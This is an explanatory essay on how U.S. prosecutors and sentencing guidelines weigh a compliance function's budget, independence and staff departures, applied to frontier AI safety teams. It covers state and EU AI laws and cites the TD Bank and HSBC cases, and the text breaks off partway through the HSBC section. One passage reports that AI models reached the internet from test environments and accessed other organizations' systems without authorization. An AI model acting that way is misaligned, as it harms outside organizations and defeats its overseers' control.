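# Resources, independence and staff departures of AI safety teams as evidence in a corporate prosecution

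## What prosecutors ask about a compliance function

A compliance program is the set of policies, people and controls a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking by its staff. The compliance function is the people who run the program day to day. U.S. federal prosecutors examine both when they investigate a company for a crime, and what they find bears on whether they charge it, the terms of any settlement and the fine. They ask how much money and staff the compliance function had, whom it answered to, how fast its people left and what happened when it objected.

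Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety teams to study, test for or reduce dangerous behavior and misuse of those models. Much about these teams is public, including the compute (processing capacity for training, running and studying models) that companies promised them and the resignations and dismissals of some of their best-known members. If prosecutors ever investigated one of these companies, they could try to use such facts the way they use facts about a compliance function. They would start from rules that predate AI safety teams and were written with fraud, bribery and price-fixing in mind.

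### How a company becomes liable for its employees' crimes

A corporation can act only through people, so federal courts hold it responsible for crimes its people commit in its service, under the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). The U.S. Department of Justice sets out the test in its *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its prosecutors. The government must show that a director, officer, employee or other agent broke the law while acting within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

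Courts interpret corporate criminal liability broadly. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had acted out of personal ambition. The appeals court affirmed the conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well and avoiding difficulties with the Food and Drug Administration. A company can be convicted even if it did not profit from the crime and the employee was not senior.

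A compliance program is also not a defense. A company can be guilty of what its employees did against its express instructions, as the court held in *United States v. Basic Construction* (1983), an antitrust case. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the court would not excuse a company that issued general instructions without trying to enforce them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". Such instructions have one modest use at trial, which is to help show that the employee did not really mean to benefit the company (*United States v. Beusch*, 1979).

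Under Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization commits an offense when someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, but it has a complete defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud, or if it was unreasonable to expect any. A British defendant can therefore use the quality of its compliance program to contest its guilt at trial, while an American defendant mostly argues about it with the prosecutor before trial or with the judge after conviction. Ethena's *Quarterly Compliance Round-up* (2026) notes that the UK's Serious Fraud Office has also revised its guidance on how to evaluate a compliance program.

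### The charging decision

Because liability is so easy to establish, much depends on prosecutors' discretion. They can decline to prosecute. They can sign a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges as long as the company keeps its promises, or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but suspend them. They can also insist on a guilty plea or seek an indictment.

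Section 9-28.300 of the Justice Manual lists eleven factors for prosecutors to consider when deciding whether to charge a company. The fifth is the adequacy and effectiveness of the company's compliance program. The seventh is what the company did to put things right, including improving the program and replacing the managers responsible. The others are the seriousness of the offense, how pervasive the wrongdoing was, the company's past misconduct, its cooperation, whether it disclosed the crime voluntarily, the harm a prosecution would do to innocent people, whether civil remedies would be adequate, whether prosecuting individuals instead would be adequate, and the interests of victims. The U.S. Department of Justice assigns no weights to the factors and tells prosecutors that in most cases no single one will decide the matter, though sometimes one, such as a very serious offense, may override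 the rest.

Prosecutors apply the same criteria to the program at two dates, the time of the offense and the time of the charging decision. A company that under-resourced its compliance function during the offense and rebuilt it afterwards does badly at the first date and better at the second. The reverse is true of a company that broke up a strong team after the offense. So evidence about budgets and departures is of little use to a prosecutor unless it is dated.

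The program also affects prosecutors' view of how pervasive the wrongdoing was. Section 9-28.500 warns against charging a company with a robust compliance program for the "single isolated act of a rogue employee". But even minor misconduct may justify charges if senior management condoned it. Management's role and conduct matter most in this assessment, since managers are responsible for a culture that discourages crime or quietly encourages it.

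Section 9-28.800, which the department last updated in January 2026, covers compliance programs most fully. Prosecutors should determine whether the program is a "paper program", one that exists in documents but lacks the money, staff or obedience to work, or whether the company "designed, implemented, resourced, reviewed, and revised" it effectively. They consider whether employees know about the program and believe the company is committed to it. They also consider whether the company had enough resources to monitor, audit and analyze the results of its compliance work, and whether employees felt able to raise concerns or learned to keep quiet.

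Prosecutors ask whether a compliance program is well designed, whether the company is applying it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The department restates the second question as "is the program adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively?" Good faith is hard to prove directly, but under this wording prosecutors can infer it from the program's budget and authority. Most evidence about resources, independence and departures would bear on the second question.

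The crime itself does not prove that the compliance program was bad, because the department accepts that honest mistakes and deliberate circumvention can defeat even a well-designed one. A company with a good program can still be charged. These principles are internal guidance and create no enforceable rights, so a company cannot ask a judge to throw out the case on the ground that prosecutors misjudged its compliance function.

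Prosecutors may also lack the expertise to judge a technical program, so the Manual recommends consulting agencies that have it. Its examples include banking and medical boards, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but no AI regulator.

On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department issued its first department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy. It covers all corporate criminal matters except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The main change is scope. The conditions for leniency and the benefits stayed substantially as the Criminal Division had set them in May 2025, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and remedies the harm in good time will avoid prosecution, except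 in what Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes as limited aggravating circumstances.

Under the 2025 policy, only the head of the Criminal Division could approve a resolution. Now the head of the relevant division or the local U.S. Attorney can do so in coordination with the Deputy Attorney General's office, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Ethena reports that a company that learns of a crime from an internal whistleblower must now go to the department as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report, to keep its credit. Previously, the company only had to meet the 120-day deadline.

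The compliance function remains just as important. According to Paul, Weiss, the department still expects companies to analyze the root cause of misconduct and to run effective, risk-based compliance programs. A working compliance function also makes the bargain easier to reach, because a company can disclose misconduct early only if someone inside it has noticed the problem.

### The questions on autonomy and resources

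Prosecutors work from a published list of questions, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (ECCP). The department's Fraud Section issued the first version in 2017, and the last known revision dates from September 2024. Section 9-28.800 of the Justice Manual, updated in January 2026, still cites the March 2023 edition, but the three basic questions are the same in both editions.

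The 2024 revision added questions about how a company manages the risk of AI misuse. *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reproduces the speech announcing the revision, in which a department official listed AI first among the additions. These questions suit any company that uses AI in its business, whether it is a bank or an AI developer. It is a separate question whether the older questions about the compliance function apply to a developer's safety team.

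The relevant part of the ECCP, "Autonomy and Resources", falls under the question about good faith. It has eight headings.

Under *structure*, prosecutors ask whether the compliance function sits inside the legal department, under a business unit, or on its own, reporting to the chief executive or the board. They ask whether the person in charge has other duties, whether the staff work on compliance full time, and why the company chose this arrangement. No particular structure is required, so prosecutors may still view an unusual one favorably if the company has a reason for it.

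*Seniority and stature* concerns the compliance function's standing within the company. The wording dates from the 2017 version of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, under which prosecutors compare compliance with other strategic functions on pay, rank, reporting line, resources and access to key decision-makers. The same heading includes the question most relevant to departures: "What has been the turnover rate for compliance and relevant control function personnel?"

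The ECCP sets no threshold for staff turnover, so a prosecutor who thinks a rate is high needs a comparison, perhaps the same team in earlier years or the company's other engineers. The rate also doesn't show why people left. It is the same whether ten people left for better pay or because executives ignored them, and only interviews or documents can establish the reason.

Prosecutors also ask what part the compliance function played in strategic and operational decisions, how the company responded when compliance staff raised concerns, and whether it ever stopped or changed a transaction as a result. The answer to the last question is more informative than most, because canceling a deal on a compliance officer's advice costs a company much more than giving that officer a senior title.

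Under *Experience and qualifications*, prosecutors ask whether compliance staff are fit for their roles and whether their level of experience has changed over time. The second question matters for any team that loses senior people, because staffing totals don't show when a company has replaced ten-year veterans with recent graduates. Prosecutors also ask how the company trains its compliance staff and who reviews their performance.

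Under *funding and resources*, prosecutors ask whether the company had enough people and money to audit, document and analyze compliance problems and to act on the results. They also ask whether the company refused any requests for resources, and on what grounds. Refusals are useful evidence because they tend to leave a dated written record of the request and the answer. But every department has some requests refused, so the grounds matter more than the refusal itself. A refusal in a year of general cuts looks quite different from one in a year when the sales budget doubled.

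*Data resources and access* covers whether compliance staff can get the information they need in time to monitor the company's activities. If something blocks their access, prosecutors ask what the company is doing about it.

Under *Proportionate resource allocation*, added in the 2024 revision, prosecutors compare the technology and other resources a company gives to compliance with those it uses elsewhere. They look for an imbalance between what it spends on capturing market opportunities and what it spends on detecting risks. According to JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance*, the revision means that compliance staff are expected to have "equivalent or reasonably similar resources" to other key functions. That is probably an overstatement, because prosecutors who ask about an imbalance are inviting the company to explain it, and few companies could show near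 parity between compliance and their main business.

*Autonomy* means independence from management. Prosecutors ask whether the compliance function reports directly to anyone on the board or its audit committee, how often it meets the directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. A compliance officer who meets the board only when the chief executive is present has limited access to it.

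The last heading, *outsourced compliance functions*, applies when a company has hired an outside firm to do some of its compliance work. Prosecutors ask why the company did so, who supervises the firm, how much company information the firm can see, and how the company has tested whether the arrangement works.

The U.S. Department of Justice says it judges each compliance program individually, considering the company's size, its industry, where it operates and how it is regulated. Prosecutors do not calculate a score, and two of them could reach different views of the same company. Outsiders learn how prosecutors applied the questions mainly from published settlements, which are supposed to describe the compliance program at the time of the crime and at the time of the settlement.

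### How courts set the fine

If the company is convicted or pleads guilty, its compliance program is considered again in the sentencing calculation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes guidelines that federal judges must consult, though they may depart from the result. Chapter Eight of the guidelines, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), covers companies.

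Section 8B2.1 defines an effective compliance and ethics program. The company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct, and promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and commitment to the law. The section sets seven minimum requirements, which cover written standards, oversight by senior people, keeping known wrongdoers out of positions of authority, training, monitoring with a channel for reporting crimes without fear of retaliation, incentives and discipline, and a proper response once a crime is discovered.

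The oversight requirement is the closest thing in American law to a rule about resources and independence. Those who run the program from day to day must have "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access to the governing authority". The governing authority is the board of directors or, where there is no board, the highest governing body. The requirement sets no figure for "adequate" resources, but under the commentary, large organizations generally have to devote more than small ones. Failure to follow applicable industry practice, or the standards in an applicable regulation, also counts against a company.

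The court starts with a base fine, which is the greatest of a table amount based on the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The court then multiplies the base fine by a minimum and a maximum multiplier to get a range. The multipliers depend on a points total called the culpability score.

Every company starts with 5 points. It gains up to 5 more if managers took part in the crime, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it, with larger companies gaining more. It can gain 1 or 2 points for similar past misconduct, 1 or 2 for violating a court order or a condition of probation, and 3 for obstructing justice. It loses 3 points for having an effective compliance program. It also loses 5 if it reported the crime promptly and before any imminent threat of exposure, cooperated fully and accepted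 responsibility, or 2 if it only cooperated and accepted responsibility.

Suppose the base fine is $100 million and the culpability score is 7. The multipliers are 1.40 and 2.80, so the fine range is $140 million to $280 million. The 3-point reduction for an effective program lowers the score to 4 and the multipliers to 0.80 and 1.60. The range is then $80 million to $160 million, which is $60 million lower at the bottom and $120 million lower at the top.

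The points and multipliers here come from the November 2025 Guidelines Manual. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised base fines to account for inflation. A base fine of $100 million corresponds to offense level 36 for offenses committed on or after November 1, 2026, and to level 37 for earlier offenses going back to November 2015.

The statutory maximum can also limit the range. Federal law generally caps a fine at twice the gain or loss from the crime when that amount exceeds the fixed limits, so a company convicted on a single count with a $100 million loss could be fined at most $200 million.

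Under section 8C2.5(f)(3), a company normally loses the reduction for an effective compliance program if any of its high-level personnel took part in the offense, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it. High-level personnel include directors, executive officers and the heads of major business units. The same applies if the person involved was in charge of the compliance program, or ran a unit of 200 or more employees in which the offense took place. If the person was a less senior manager with substantial authority, the court presumes that the program was ineffective unless the company proves otherwise.

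Here, a person is willfully ignorant if they know of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate possible unlawful conduct but do not investigate. The company may therefore lose its reduction if an executive receives a clear internal warning of a possible crime and does nothing about it.

A company can keep the reduction despite a guilty executive if it meets four conditions together:

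- the people who run the compliance program have direct reporting obligations to the governing authority or a suitable part of it, such as the board's audit committee
- the program detected the offense before outsiders discovered it or were reasonably likely to
- the company promptly reported the offense to the government
- nobody with operational responsibility for the program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it

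Under the first condition, the reporting line can affect the size of the fine. For example, a company with 3,000 employees and the same $100 million base fine would start with 5 points and gain 4 if an executive condoned the crime.

| Circumstances | Score | Fine range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive condoned the offense, no reductions | 9 | $180–360 million |
| Company also reported promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 4 | $80–160 million |
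| Company also met all four conditions and had an effective program | 1 | $20–40 million |

If the company satisfies everything except the direct reporting condition, it stays in the middle row.

A compliance officer with "direct reporting obligations" can still have an ordinary boss in management. The commentary requires only that the officer have express authority to communicate personally with the board or its committee, promptly on any matter involving actual or potential crime, and at least once a year on how the program is working.

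This definition is in the commentary rather than the guideline itself. In October 2026, the Supreme Court heard argument over whether judges must defer to such commentary. The justices appeared skeptical of the arguments against deference, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. If they ended deference, a judge could read the phrase more strictly or more loosely.

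Chapter Eight also gives the program some smaller roles. A judge may consider the lack of an effective program when choosing a fine within the range. The court must put a company on probation if it has 50 or more employees and still has no such program at sentencing. The fine calculation applies to fraud, bribery and money laundering, among other crimes, but not to environmental offenses, for which judges use the general sentencing statutes.

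Very few companies have received the 3-point reduction. Watnik (2023), citing the Commission's thirty-year review of these guidelines, reports that 10.4 percent of sentenced organizations had a compliance and ethics program, but only 11 organizations, or 0.5 percent, got a lower culpability score for it. If both percentages refer to the same group, about one in twenty organizations with a program got the lower score.

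Selection is probably part of the explanation, since companies with good programs are more likely to avoid conviction. The rules also contribute, because the usual ways of reaching a high score, such as a guilty manager or a repeat offense, are also reasons to doubt the program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) nonetheless credits the guidelines with significant influence on corporate America. That can be true because companies build compliance programs with prosecutors in mind and get most of the benefit before sentencing. Evidence that a compliance function was underfunded or ignored would likewise matter most in the negotiation over charges.

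## Whether an AI safety team counts as a compliance function

The rules on compliance functions concern staff who try to keep a company from breaking the law. Many people on AI safety teams instead study whether a future model might deceive its operators, or whether a current one could help someone make a nerve agent. No general criminal statute prohibits a company from building a model that could do either. If these teams are not part of the compliance function, prosecutors cannot answer their questions about that function by looking at the teams' budgets, managers and departures.

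A defense lawyer would start with the purpose of a compliance program, which is to prevent and detect crime. Under the Justice Manual, prosecutors look for a program designed to catch the misconduct "most likely to occur in a particular corporation's line of business". The lawyer would argue that misconduct here means things employees do, while a model that behaves badly is a faulty product. On this view, the engineers who study its faults are more like a drug company's toxicologists than its compliance officers, and staff turnover among them is not evidence of how well the compliance program works.

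The lawyer could add that counting safety teams as compliance functions would punish the wrong companies. No federal law requires an AI developer to employ alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. A company that hires fifty of them and later cuts the group to twenty has a record of cuts, while a competitor that never hired any does not. If prosecutors held the cuts against the first company, other companies would learn not to start such a team.

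This argument is right about some safety staff and wrong about others.

### What the guidance covers besides compliance officers

Several of the ECCP's questions extend beyond the compliance department. The U.S. Department of Justice's questions about turnover and refused requests cover control functions as well as compliance, and its comparison of resources also covers risk management.

The ECCP does not define a control function. In a passage on training, the department mentions "compliance, internal audit, or other risk management functions" as places where employees should take problems. The ECCP also includes questions about gatekeepers, meaning people with the authority to approve or certify something. That description fits a testing team that must sign off on a model before release fairly well, but not a research group that publishes papers.

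Prosecutors also evaluate whether internal audit is independent and accurate, as an indicator of whether compliance staff have real power. They could use the treatment of a safety team in the same way, arguing that a company that ignored its safety researchers probably ignored its compliance officers too. This argument works even if the safety team is not a compliance function, but it is weak because a company may listen to its lawyers and not its researchers.

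A second possible reply draws on the ECCP's questions about AI. In March 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told the Criminal Division to add them, according to Mondaq. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to comply with criminal laws. They also ask how it curbs "negative or unintended consequences" of technology in its commercial business, and how it guards against deliberate or reckless misuse.

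The question about unintended consequences could cover nearly everything a safety team does at a company whose commercial business is AI, but a narrower reading is more natural. The question appears under a heading about managing emerging risks "to Ensure Compliance with Applicable Law", and most of the questions around it suit a company that uses AI as a tool. The department seems to have had in mind something like a bank whose lending software breaks the law, rather than a developer studying whether its model would resist being shut down. On this reading, a safety team matters to the extent that its work helps the company obey a particular law.

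### Four kinds of safety staff

Lawyers and compliance officers clearly belong to a compliance function. AI companies, like other large technology companies, need them to handle export controls, sanctions, privacy and statements to investors. Their resignations seldom make the news, so the public tends to know little about them. The best-known departures from AI companies are those of researchers, whose work is the hardest to describe as compliance.

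Teams that police misuse by customers write the rules for using a model, run software that flags suspicious conversations, and ban accounts. Their work resembles that of a bank's anti-money-laundering staff. But federal law requires a bank to have an anti-money-laundering program and makes it a crime to willfully go without one, whereas AI developers have no equivalent general duty to watch their customers.

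Some AI safety work is legally required. U.S. companies may not serve customers covered by sanctions, and online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about and can be fined if they knowingly and willfully fail to. A misuse team that does this work is a compliance function for that part of its job, whatever the company calls it.

Teams that test models for dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, are harder to classify. They measure, for example, how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Running such tests badly is generally not a crime, but lying to investors about the results can be. How closely a testing team resembles a compliance function therefore depends on what the company has promised about its tests and whether a law requires them.

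Long-term alignment researchers resemble a compliance function less than other AI safety staff do. Some of them work on models that do not exist yet. OpenAI, for example, set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI more capable than people, and disbanded it in May 2024. This kind of research can take years and can fail for reasons unrelated to funding. A prosecutor would struggle to name a crime by the company that more of it would have prevented.

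Recent incidents narrow the gap somewhat. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models accessing other organizations' systems without authorization, after the models reached the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. A model is not an employee, so its acts do not make the company liable in the way an employee's would, and an accident lacks the necessary intent. But if alignment or security staff warned executives that a test would probably lead to another break-in, and the executives ran it anyway, those staff would look much more like a control function. This is speculative, because the law on crimes committed through AI systems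 is undeveloped.

### Proposals to manage AI safety like compliance

Some scholars want AI companies to organize safety work the way banks and other large companies organize risk management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies a standard corporate model to AI companies. In this model, the managers whose work creates a risk are responsible for controlling it. Separate risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. A testing team within the research department would belong to the first group, while one that reported to a chief risk officer would belong to the second, even if both ran identical tests.

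In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposed that developers set up a team to assess their risk management continuously. The team would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. Schuett expected it to give directors a more accurate view of the risks and to serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He concedes that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that an audit team adds cost and friction, and that much depends on whether its members are willing to find fault. Since prosecutors already examine internal audit, such a team would fall within the ECCP much more clearly than a research group does.

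*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood, Schuett and colleagues, discusses reviews in which an independent party would determine whether a company is following its safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The paper treats these as rules that a company can obey or break, as a compliance officer would treat a code of conduct.

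A safety framework is not by itself a compliance program in the sense prosecutors use, because a company can break its own rules without breaking the law. That has begun to change as legislatures require companies to have frameworks and follow them.

### Duties under California, New York and EU law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

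These companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters. The operative text also requires them to comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and, as ZwillGen notes, institutes internal governance controls. The governance provision requires a company to describe its approach to practices that ensure it carries out the framework, but the law sets no minimum staffing or funding and prescribes no reporting line.

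Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. That seems fair on resources, since a company could comply with a very small safety team if its framework promised little.

Under SB 53, a company that skips a test its framework promises before release violates state law, and the testing team's job is partly to prevent that violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

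The law even defines some of the risks by reference to crimes. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. One kind of incident is a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But a compliance program is supposed to prevent actual crimes by the company, not acts by a model that would be crimes if a person did them.

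New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to safety frameworks, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks required by New York and California as identical. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but that requirement is gone if the frameworks are now identical.

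It could return in another form. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already requires many banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board at least once a year. It might write a similar rule for AI developers, if its authority under the act extends that far.

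Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European rules are the most specific about responsibility and resources. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are those large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

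In that chapter, signatories commit to assigning four responsibilities:

- a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk
- executives in charge of research or products manage the risks from their own work
- at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run research or product development
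- someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works

This is close to the structure that Schuett proposed. Under the code, the company's management must also oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people with these responsibilities, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. An American prosecutor has no document of similar standing that treats computing power as a resource a safety team needs. However, the code sets no amounts, so "appropriate" is as open to argument as "adequate" is in the Sentencing Guidelines.

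Even the binding duties in the AI Act can be unclear. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, its scope depends on a disputed definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Who enforces them | Penalty |
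| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | California attorney general | Civil |
| RAISE Act | No, takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York's new office and attorney general | Civil |
| EU AI Act, with the code as a voluntary route | Yes, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | Administrative fine |

Breaking these rules is not in itself a crime, so they do not make a safety team a crime-prevention team. Their effect on a federal case would be indirect. A prosecutor could cite a violation of SB 53 as a failure to meet an applicable regulatory standard, which counts against a company's compliance program at sentencing. The defense would reply that a standard is "applicable" only if it concerns the kind of crime at issue.

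### Federal policy in 2026

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord says companies should have four layers of control, which are internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

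The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". It may still matter in a prosecution, because the six companies have signed a document that describes safety work as controls for auditors to check and directors to oversee. That makes it harder for them to argue later that their safety teams only do research. Prosecutors might also cite the accord as evidence of industry practice, although a two-month-old promise by six companies is better evidence of their intentions.

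The Trump administration drafted an executive order calling for a more formal scheme, a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to Jones Walker. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft federal bill that would preempt (override) state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

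The dispute continued in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since the previous December. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 continues to apply unless Congress or a court displaces it. If either did, a safety framework would again be a voluntary promise in the United States, though lying to investors about it could still be fraud.

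### The same testing team in two cases

Suppose a company's framework says that a team will test every new model for biological and hacking abilities before release. The team has six people, but its leader estimates that the work needs 15. In March the leader asks for nine more, and the finance chief refuses. In June the company releases a model with half of the biological tests unfinished.

In the first case, the company told investors that the model had passed every test, and prosecutors are considering a charge of wire fraud. They must show that someone made a materially false statement as part of a scheme to obtain money or property, and intended to defraud. The unfinished tests help show that the statement was false. If the speaker had seen the refused request, it helps show that they knew this. Prosecutors can use both pieces of evidence in these ways even if the testing team is not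 a compliance function.

Prosecutors evaluating a compliance program ask what information the company collected to help detect "the type of misconduct in question". Here the misconduct is a false claim about testing, and the testing team has the information that would expose it. Understaffing on that team is therefore relevant, particularly if nobody had time to check the company's statements. The company could answer that checking statements to investors was the lawyers' job and that it had plenty of lawyers. That answer is good if the lawyers asked the testing team and got a reassuring reply, but poor if they never asked.

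In the second case, a customer uses the same model to plan a shooting and kills four people. The customer is not the company's employee or agent, so the company is not automatically responsible for the crime. To convict it of aiding the killings, federal prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended to help, and understaffing does not suggest such intent. A state prosecutor might allege that the company was reckless or criminally negligent, and evidence that it ignored warnings could then matter. But neither the ECCP nor the federal Sentencing Guidelines bind state prosecutors and courts.

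Prosecutors would learn more from examining the misuse team than the testing team. The testing team looked for biological and hacking abilities, so 15 testers would have been no more likely than six to notice a customer asking about rifles. Prosecutors would want to know whether the misuse team's software flagged the account, whether anyone read the flag, and how many flags each reviewer had to handle in a day.

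The answer changes if the customer killed people with a toxin and one of the unfinished tests covered that toxin. The refused request would then be central to an argument that the company disregarded a known danger, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the model's help contributed to the deaths. If SB 53 covered the company, California's attorney general could sue over the skipped test even without criminal charges.

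## How weak and strong compliance functions have counted in other industries

No prosecutor has yet used a safety team's budget or departures against a frontier AI company, but prosecutors have used similar facts about compliance staff against banks and, to a lesser extent, an aircraft maker. The settlements in those cases usually include a statement of facts that the company has admitted. These statements are better evidence than press accounts, but the two sides negotiate them, and prosecutors have little reason to include facts that don't support the outcome.

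### TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate reports of cash transactions, and launder money. Its U.S. parent company pleaded guilty to related charges. Senior executives had held every department, including anti-money-laundering, to a "flat cost paradigm", meaning that budgets should not grow from year to year.

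According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the bank spent less on anti-money-laundering work in the United States in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose about 26 percent over that period. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance in an email to the executive responsible for that budget, which stayed roughly flat.

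The bank used software rules, which it called scenarios, to look for suspicious transactions. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no new scenarios and removed at least nine. The software also skipped most paper checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, a network that carries payroll deposits and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it left 92 percent of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, unscreened.

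Some of the scenarios the bank did run could almost never have flagged anyone. In 2020 it applied two of them to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. They were set to flag customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days.

A qualified officer ran the U.S. program, which had written policies, and prosecutors acknowledged that parts of it "appeared adequate on paper". The officer was responsible for the program's budget and staffing, but the chief anti-money-laundering officer had to approve the annual budget and every hire. The technology team also reported to the chief, so the U.S. officer believed that technology problems were outside her supervision. In their self-assessments, both officers boasted of staying within the flat budget.

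Nicole M. Argentieri, head of the U.S. Department of Justice's Criminal Division, said when announcing the plea that the bank had "placed profits over compliance" (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*). The department's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with the bank lists the flat budget as evidence of how pervasive the offense was, and states that senior executives understood how the budget was affecting the compliance program and repeatedly failed to fix the problem. The bank's culpability score was 10, including 5 points for involvement or tolerance by high-level personnel.

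That score made no difference to the bank's own fine in practice, because it gave a range of $300 million to $600 million and the parties agreed that the statutory maximum was $500,000. Most of what the bank owed was a $452 million forfeiture, which prosecutors calculated from the value of the misreported and laundered transactions. The parent company agreed to pay $1.43 billion, a penalty more closely tied to the underfunding because one of the parent's two offenses was failing to maintain an adequate program. The total, including regulators' penalties, was $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The bank also accepted five years of probation and an independent monitor for three years.

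The flat budget explains much of why TD Bank faced charges. A bank's willful failure to maintain an adequate program is a crime, so evidence that executives knowingly withheld money helps prove both the failure and the willfulness. The budget explains less about the rest of the case. Five employees took payments to help launderers, and the bank left a customer's name off more than 500 reports although it knew he had made the transactions. Prosecutors also limited the bank's discount for cooperation to 20 percent, partly because it had not told them about the gap in its monitoring.

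### HSBC

HSBC settled a similar case in December 2012. From 2006 to 2010, the bank's U.S. subsidiary failed to stop at least $881 million in drug money from passing through it. In 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), senior business executives told the anti-money-laundering department to freeze staffing as part of a drive to cut costs and raise return on equity.

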